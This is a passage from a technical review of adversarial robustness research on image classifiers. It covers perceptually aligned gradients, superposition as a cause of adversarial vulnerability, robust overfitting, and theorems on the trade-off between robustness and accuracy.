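Plotting the gradient that an attacker follows as an image shows which pixels affect the loss most. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plots these gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed the edges of the object, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling.

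They also ran PGD with budgets far above those used in training, such as an ℓ2 distance of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.314. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like another class. When Ilyas and colleagues reconstructed photographs through a standard network, the results still looked like the random starting pictures, while reconstructions through a robust network came to resemble the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2019 that robust networks also have more neurons (single numbers in a layer) that correspond to concepts people recognise.

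Tsipras and colleagues suggested that people already ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them becomes more like human vision. That doesn't explain how the gradients change, since the training objective never refers to people. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed a geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, called the *data manifold*. Making a cat's ear slightly longer gives another plausible image and so stays on the manifold, but adding pixel noise leaves it. For very small random changes, the share of a network's sensitivity that comes from leaving the manifold is

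$$\frac{\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}}f\rVert^2+\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}}f\rVert^2},$$

where the two terms are the parts of the gradient that point along the manifold and away from it. This is also the share of the gradient that points away from the manifold. A network that mostly ignores implausible changes must therefore have a gradient made mostly of plausible ones.

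Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is always 0 in real photographs, and a model's score is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4), so 16/25 of its squared length, or 64%, points off the manifold of real photographs. Reducing the second weight to 1 lowers that share to 10% without changing the score of any real photograph. Training for robustness penalises sensitivity in every direction, but only sensitivity along the manifold helps accuracy, so the model can lose off-manifold sensitivity with less harm to accuracy.

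Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks with increasing amounts of several kinds of robust training. At first, only the sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell. With more robust training, the sensitivity to plausible changes also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate level of robustness, so a natural-looking gradient isn't a measure of robustness. As a stand-in for human judgement, they measured how similar the gradients were to the changes a diffusion model would make to a noisy image. They have no proof that robust training works this way in deep networks.

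They argue that the gradient should highlight only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of digits and found that a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, with a larger gap than in a standard network. But in the Waterbirds dataset, a sea background predicts the label, so it would also count as information about the class. A recognisable gradient is therefore evidence that the network uses something visible, which may still be a shortcut.

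*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose and mouth, and that more robust models leak more information to reconstruction attacks. This supports Torp and colleagues' argument that robust features make training images easier to recover. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. Samples from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. The set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

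### Three features in two dimensions

Gradients show how a network responds to pixels, but not how its layers store features. In research on how layers store features, a feature is any property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activity, whether or not the property correlates with the label. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

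Take three features in a layer with two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The overlap between any two, the product of their unit vectors, is −½. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the network's reading of the first is

$$a_1-\tfrac12 a_2-\tfrac12 a_3.$$

This causes no trouble if only one feature is active at a time. When the first feature has strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the network can set the negative ones to zero. But if an attacker can change each strength by up to 0.2, lowering the first and raising the other two reduces the first reading by 0.4. Half of that reduction comes from the two unrelated features.

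The effect grows with the number of features. A hundred directions spread as evenly as possible through 50 dimensions overlap by about 0.1. If the attacker moves each of the other 99 features by 0.05, in whichever direction helps, the reading of the target changes by 99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5. Moving the target feature itself by 0.05 would change the reading by only 0.05. Ordinary images rarely activate so many features at once, so the overlap reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

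*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed superposition as an explanation of adversarial examples. In the paper's small models, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, though the paper acknowledged other explanations that don't require superposition.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis took this further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

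$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Researchers trained 30 versions of a model that reconstructs its input using ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so the model represents more of them. The adversarial attack changed the input vector by 10% of its length to increase the reconstruction error.

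Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap was about half as large in the robust model. Some models were more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

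Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activity h from a long list of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

$$\min\ \Big\lVert h-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ above zero.}$$

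Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of four ImageNet ResNet18s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from k directions at a time, chosen from a learned list, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. The lists were eight times as long as the layer was wide, and k was 8, 16 or 32. At each k, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In another test, images attacked with PGD activated an average of 351 directions in the last stage of a ResNet18, compared with 126 for clean images.

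Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower it, but robust training might concentrate a layer's activity on fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct with any compression method. Comparing the autoencoders with ordinary linear compression of the same activity would help distinguish the two explanations. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis also tested the relationship in only one direction, by changing robustness and measuring reconstruction error. They had no way to change superposition in a ResNet18 and measure robustness.

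In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. In a toy classifier with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and projected gradient descent (PGD) found almost exactly the perturbations predicted from the overlaps between features.

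Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with narrow layers of different widths. Each class has its own direction in the narrow layer, and the overlaps between these directions predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This is good evidence that attacks exploit overlap when there is a lot of it. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the ten class directions barely overlapped. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

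Other results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by their share p of a layer's total activity:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The feature count F depends on how evenly activity is spread across features, so ten equally active features count as ten, but the count falls to little more than one if one of them dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Adversarial training as much as doubled F on two-class tasks. On ten-class tasks it cut F by up to 60%, although wide networks could still gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it cut F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

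The two ResNet results may be compatible. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to remove features when the task is hard for the size of the network. But their networks became more robust in both cases, so less superposition can't be the general reason adversarial training works. They caution that the feature count depends on the autoencoder's settings and is useful only for comparisons.

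### Which features does the robust toy model drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. He tested this in a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. So that he knew the two groups in advance, he multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features, while the standard model dropped none at two of those levels.

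The match is perfect, but the difference in scale between robust and non-robust features may be enough to produce it. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 in this dataset. Non-robust features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker can completely erase or invent any one of them. An active robust feature is at least 4.6, so it always survives. Dropping a non-robust feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a robust one. Training on random noise of a similar size might have the same result and would be a useful control.

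The task also differs from classification, for which Ilyas and colleagues defined non-robust features. The toy model reconstructs its input and has no labels, so each feature matters only for its own reconstruction and can't help predict a class or mislead the model about one. In a classifier, a faint pattern can be worth keeping because it separates two classes that look alike.

The formula in the paper can't support Elimadi's further claim that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with the rest. It computes WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 table of overlaps between hidden units, whereas overlaps between the 100 features would come from WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. Even with the right table, a dropped feature's direction has almost zero length, so rescaling it to full length, as he did, could magnify whatever training happened to leave behind. The count of dropped features, which doesn't depend on this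 calculation, still shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing weak signals. Whether the same happens to non-robust features in image classifiers remains to be tested.

### Shared features and robust overfitting

The features a network uses also change during adversarial training. In *robust overfitting*, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

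Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of *cross-class features*, which several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network uses these features, they split each class score into the contributions from each number in the network's representation. They averaged these lists of contributions over the attacked test images of each class and calculated the cosine similarity between the averaged lists for every pair of classes. Their score is the sum of the positive similarities, which can't exceed 90 with ten classes because it counts each of the 45 pairs twice. The table gives this score and robust accuracy at three points in training.

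| Training budget | Score, epoch 10 | Score, best epoch | Score, last epoch | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At every budget, the similarity between classes rises until robust accuracy peaks, after which the similarity falls below its early value. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how the loss treats features that classes share. Wheels help distinguish a car from a frog, so a network with a high loss benefits from using them, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the network gets most training images right, it can lower its loss further by no longer using wheels and relying on a feature only cars have, such as the shape of the roof.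 It then has less evidence for classifying a new image under attack.

They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training sets the weight on the shared features to zero. Yet a positive weight on those features, up to the weight on the class's own feature, would always make the classifier more likely to be right under attack.

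The explanation also fits the benefit of *soft labels*, which spread some probability over other classes, for example 80% "car" and 15% "truck". Training on such labels puts less pressure on a network to stop using wheels as a feature. When Wei and colleagues took the soft labels from another network, the similarity score hardly fell between the best epoch and the last, and robust overfitting decreased.

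The evidence is still mostly a correlation over the course of training. In the first row of the table, the network has a higher similarity score at epoch 10 than at the last epoch but lower robust accuracy, so the use of shared features can't determine robustness by itself. Soft labels also change things other than the use of shared features, so they are an imperfect test of whether that use causes robustness. The results also depend on how similarity is averaged. When Wei and colleagues compared all pairs of individual images instead of class averages, the similarities stayed near zero throughout training. The pattern returned when they compared each image only with its closest match in the other class.

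Robust accuracy declined after epoch 108, but this measurement alone would not have suggested a cause. The similarity scores did suggest one, although they show only that the contributions to different class scores became less alike. The claim that the lost features include wheels is an interpretation based on maps of the image regions that influenced the network in selected examples. Sparse autoencoders leave similar room for interpretation, since a longer list of directions can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and it is unclear which version the network uses. A more direct test would be to remove the supposed wheel feature from the network and check whether robust accuracy falls for cars and trucks but not for frogs.

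## Proofs in simplified models of data

It is hard to remove one feature from a trained network without disturbing others. In a mathematical model of data, the researcher writes down the rule that generates the inputs and so knows every feature in advance. The researcher can then prove which features training selects and how much robustness reduces accuracy, but the proofs apply only to data that follow the rule.

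### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

The best-known model comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature x₁ and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Let p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/30, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is about 99.9% accurate on clean inputs.

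An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature. This changes their means from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature x₁ from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone scores 95% with or without the attack. The most accurate classifier on clean data uses all 901 features and scores 99.95%, but it scores below 1% under this attack.

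Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

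The proof compares attacked inputs with clean ones. Let e_a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and e_d its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Its clean error is 0.95e_a + 0.05e_d. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks like a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can label the attacked input correctly only by giving an answer that would be an error on the clean one, which happens at rate e_d. By the same argument, it labels the remaining 5% of attacked inputs correctly at rate e_a, so

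$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ 0.95\,e_d+0.05\,e_a\ \le\ 19\,(0.05\,e_d+0.95\,e_a)=19\times\text{clean error}.$$

The attacker needs a budget of at least 2η to turn one class's weak features into the other's. The strong feature's mistakes must be independent of the weak features, because otherwise the attacked inputs would not resemble any clean ones. The proof can swap the two classes because they are equally frequent. If p were 1, the strong feature would always be correct and the bound would disappear. The bound does not require the weak features to be independent of each other, but the averaging classifier needs this independence to reach 99.9% accuracy. The theorem holds for classifiers of any complexity and any amount of training data.

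How much clean accuracy a classifier loses by being robust depends mostly on the attack budget ε. At ε = 0.05, a classifier that rounds x₁ to ±1 and weights the weak features suitably can reach 99.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 97.9% under attack, so it loses almost no clean accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved how standard and adversarial training differ in this model. The proof assumes a linear classifier with a common margin-based loss, unlimited data and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d). Standard training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and its accuracy is p both on clean inputs and under attack. The pattern was similar when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated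 with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the attack budget.

### Natural error and boundary error

The split of robust error behind TRADES also describes this example. Zhang and colleagues call its two parts natural error (clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong) and boundary error (inputs that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary). For every classifier and every distribution,

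$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the split with an even simpler dataset. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer.

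| Data | Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features, ε = 0.2 | Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Strong and weak features, ε = 0.2 | Strong feature only | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Stripes | Knows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripes | Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

On the striped data, the classifier that minimizes the TRADES objective approaches the one that labels every stripe correctly as the weight β on stable predictions goes to zero, and approaches the constant classifier as β grows.

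The trade-off in these examples comes from the data. The stripes in Zhang and colleagues' example touch, and the two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap. The equation alone does not imply a trade-off, since a classifier could have low error of both kinds.

### Do photographs of different classes lie far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, even after an attacker moves it by less than r. The classifier outputs the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the output stays correct. The score for each class is the input's distance to that class divided by r,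 so moving the input a distance d changes each score by at most d/r.

They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with a few broad groups of classes). They excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from those two.

| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Twice the budget |
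|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

The theorem is sound, but the measurement only weakly supports its premise, because the theorem concerns every image that could occur and the table covers only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that images close to another class must at least be too rare to show up in the test sets.

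The same measurement would not have detected the trade-off in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. For two inputs with opposite labels, the chance that they differ by less than 0.4, twice the budget, in a given weak feature is about 22%. The chance that they do so in all 900 weak features is 0.22⁹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. Any dataset of realistic size drawn from this model would therefore look well separated, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the model's distribution. The distribution itself is not separated, though, as Yang and colleagues correctly point out, because a Gaussian can take any value.

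Separation also doesn't make a classifier learnable. If someone labelled the photographs at random, those with different labels would still be far apart as long as no two photographs were nearly identical. A robust classifier could fit all of these labels but would be useless on new photographs.

### Too little data, or too simple a model

Training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 point to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained network was evidently complex enough to fit the training set robustly, since it classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but it was right on only 43.5% of attacked test images. They then added *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For TRADES with β = 6, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, with clean accuracy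 almost unchanged at 84.7%. With ordinary adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy slightly but didn't improve robustness. Clean accuracy in all these runs remained at least seven points below the 93.9% of a standard network.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) traces the trade-off to finite training data. A small regression example shows how adding correctly labeled training inputs can increase error. Suppose the correct answer equals feature A, which has variance 1, while feature B is irrelevant but has variance 10. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. If no training input involves A or B yet, both weights are zero and the average squared error is 1. Adding one input with A = B = 1 and the correct answer, 1, changes both weights to ½ and raises the error to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

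Unlabeled inputs can prevent this. In *robust self-training*, a standard model labels a large pool of them, and the robust model has to stay close to those labels while fitting the perturbed examples. In the regression example, B varies a lot across the pool, so putting weight on it would move many predictions away from those labels. The weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to about 0.09. The 2020 paper proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise.

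Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training sets were very small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added data. This seems to contradict the finite-data explanation, but the 2020 paper also cites simulations in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. A growing gap at ordinary dataset sizes is therefore compatible with either explanation.

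A third explanation is that the model is too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe a result that Nakkiran proved in 2019 for linear classifiers on one particular problem:

$$(\text{robust error})+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1\qquad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

If γ is ½, a classifier with a clean error of 1% must have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran interpreted the trade-off as a conflict between robustness and simplicity, which a more complex classifier could avoid.

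This can happen if each of the 900 weak features is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the label 55% of the time. Each feature's mean is still 0.1y and its variance is still almost 1. A linear classifier that averages the raw values still fails under a budget of 0.2. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, removes the perturbation completely and scores about 99.9% with or without the attack. Rounding is nonlinear, but a neural network can approximate it.

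These results are mathematically compatible because they concern different conditions. For some distributions, no classifier is both accurate and robust. For others, one exists, but training may not find it because there is too little data, the model is too simple, or both. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a larger model would not help with the distribution they study. Morris and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a result about linear classifiers, which would make it another case where the model is too simple.

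The disagreement is about whether the classes in photographs are separated at the usual perturbation budgets. If they are, the overlap in the model of Tsipras and colleagues can't explain why robust networks lose accuracy. Separation wouldn't rule out their weaker claim that, even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when training removes those features. More data should close the accuracy gap if the cause is too few samples, and a more flexible model should close it if the cause is too simple a model, but neither would remove a trade-off built into the distribution.

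### Which feature does training learn first?

The theorems so far are mostly about which classifiers exist, while other proofs are about how the weights change during training. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2025) model an image as a set of patches. Each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of them plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is faint but appears in many, like patterns in the cat's fur.

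In one of their simulations, an image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, and the budget is 1.2. The network has two layers, and its units respond to weak signals in proportion to the cube of the signal. Early in standard training, the weights A on the robust feature and B on the non-robust one grow roughly as

$$\Delta A\ \propto\ 1\times 2^3\times A^2=8A^2,\qquad\qquad \Delta B\ \propto\ 15\times 1^3\times B^2=15B^2.$$

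Growth depends on the square of the current weight, so the lead compounds. If both weights start at the same small size, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then labels the training images correctly, the loss approaches zero and learning nearly stops. Li and Li proved that a network trained this way classifies new clean images almost perfectly but fails on almost all attacked ones. The attack replaces one class's faint feature with another's, and an attacker can design it without seeing the network.

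Adversarial training begins in the same way. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, however, the attacker can erase it, because the attack budget of 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1. The weight on that feature then stops growing. The attacker can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, so its weight keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, the change came around epoch 150. Before then, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

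The proof assumes that all features are perpendicular, that the input has very many dimensions, and that the attacker takes a single gradient step. It also assumes that the non-robust patches outweigh the robust one in the sums above. If the robust strength were 3, the robust sum would be 27 and the non-robust sum 15, so standard training would favour the robust feature. Because the robust features alone are enough to classify nearly every image, adversarial training in this model does not reduce clean accuracy. The proof can therefore explain why training changes which features a network uses, but not why robust networks do worse on ordinary photographs.

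Li and Li also tracked real networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested for robust features on images copied through a robust network, and for non-robust features on images copied through a standard one. Standard training mostly raised accuracy on the non-robust copies, and adversarial training shifted the balance towards the robust ones. These tests share the weakness of the 2019 dataset they imitate, since images copied through a robust network still contain patterns that an attacker can easily reverse.

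### A shortcut in the XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, ask the corresponding question about spurious features. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks on small random batches. Every input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is

$$y=-x_1x_2,$$

which is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. This rule is known as exclusive or, XOR. The third value, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a minority of examples with share λ. The remaining values are random.

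The shortcut is easier to learn because x₃ predicts the label by itself, while x₁ or x₂ alone is right only half the time. A unit that gives some weight to x₃ lowers the loss immediately. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that in a two-layer network this weight grows exponentially and soon exceeds all the others. The network then becomes confident on the majority examples and their loss is small, which slows further learning and keeps the XOR feature weak. After about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows.

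The full theorem requires the shortcut to be nearly perfect, with the minority share λ shrinking towards zero faster than 1/log d. The analysis of the early phase, in which the shortcut grows fastest, doesn't need this condition. For a constant minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network keeps the shortcut and eventually also learns XOR in separate units.

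This bears on two of the remedies for planted shortcuts. Just Train Twice relies on the network learning the shortcut before the core feature, and the early phase of the proof supports that. Retraining the last layer works only if the network has learned both features. In the extreme case the theorem covers, it has barely learned the core feature, so the new layer would have little to use. The preliminary evidence is more favourable to retraining when the minority share is constant and training is longer.

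The feature x₃ is spurious but also robust, because it is too large for a small perturbation to flip. Adversarial training with a small budget therefore probably would not remove this shortcut.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

Morris and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, study a learner with no limit on the complexity of its classifier. They compare two decision boundaries for a problem with two classes. One belongs to the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible clean error. The other belongs to a classifier with the lowest possible robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded region, they prove that the distance between the two classifiers is at most

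$$C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\qquad C_1\,\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The distance between two classifiers here is the furthest that any point one classifier assigns to a class lies from the region the other assigns to that class. The inputs in each class must have a continuous density near the boundary, and the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

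A rough calculation explains the square root. When the attack budget ε is small, the extra error under attack is proportional to ε times the length of the boundary, because the vulnerable inputs are those near the boundary. Cutting off a corner of size s shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s, which reduces this error by an amount proportional to εs. The cut also mislabels an area proportional to s², where the densities differ by an amount proportional to s, so it adds error proportional to s³. The two effects balance when s is about √ε.

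The theorem bounds a distance, not a loss of accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with a large trade-off in accuracy. If many inputs lie close to the boundary, a small shift can change the labels of most of them. For the average of the 900 weak features, a typical input is 0.1 from the boundary in ℓ∞ distance, so moving the boundary by the budget of 0.2 could relabel nearly every input.

In the smooth case, C₁ is proportional to the number of input dimensions, d, which can make the bound large for images. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and a budget of ε = 8/255, the bound is about 96 times a further constant that depends on the data, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Unless that constant is very small, the bound is uninformative for such images. Morris and colleagues' version for finite datasets requires at least roughly ε^(−1.5d) samples, which is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ for CIFAR-10. Real training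 might need far fewer samples, but the guarantee would not apply.

### Learning a robust classifier from examples

All the proofs above concern a classifier for one task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) considers a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer receives N labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, and classifies the input without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. The attacker may perturb the input but not the examples.

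In each task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Tasks differ only by a random rotation, which the transformer has to work out from the examples. The ℓ2 budget must be smaller than the length of μ. For one task in its unrotated form, the most robust classifier is linear, with weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\ \tau\,\lVert w\rVert_2=\text{budget}.$$

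With no attacker, τ is zero and the formula gives the Bayes classifier. Suppose there are two features, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The Bayes weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature has a small mean but a much smaller variance. With an attack budget of 0.54, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.20.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
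|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 and 0.20 | 86.0% | 69.2% |

If both features had the same variance, τ would rescale all the weights equally, and the Bayes classifier would also be the most robust one. In this model, robustness lowers standard accuracy only when the variances differ in a way that changes the best direction, for example when the small features are more consistent than the large ones.

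Kumano proved that a linear transformer, which lacks the nonlinear steps of an ordinary one, can handle every task in the family with one fixed set of weights, and that its robust error exceeds the lowest possible by an amount proportional to 1/N. The transformer needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances in the directions that help separate the classes, which is two in this example. Kumano also reports that adversarial training across many tasks finds suitable weights, that standard training does not find them even with unlimited data, and that robust predictions need more examples than standard ones. The result shows that robustness can carry over to new tasks of the same kind, but it does not cover language models or photographs.

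### From Gaussian and patch data to photographs

A proof about artificial data can be enough to refute a general claim. Tsipras and colleagues proved that enough data and a large enough network do not always give both accuracy and robustness, and Yang and colleagues proved that robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Applying such a proof to photographs requires showing that they meet its assumptions, and small departures from those assumptions can matter a great deal.

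The 900 weak features give 99.9% accuracy because their errors are independent. If every pair of them had a correlation of just 0.01, averaging them would give only 83%, and a standard classifier would already depend mainly on the strong feature. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Replacing the Gaussian values with +1 and −1 removed the trade-off, although the means stayed the same and the variances barely changed, so matching a few statistics of real images is not enough to show that the trade-off applies to them. The features in these models are also coordinates or directions that the theorist chose. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph, so their strengths can't all be compared with the budget.

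The proofs can offer a possible mechanism for photographs and predictions to test. For instance, Li and Li's simulations show a long early phase of adversarial training in which the model has perfect clean accuracy but no robustness. In the CIFAR-10 training run that Wei and colleagues recorded, robust accuracy was already 36.9% after 10 of 200 epochs, so if the network went through such a phase, it ended very early.

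## Leaderboards and large training runs

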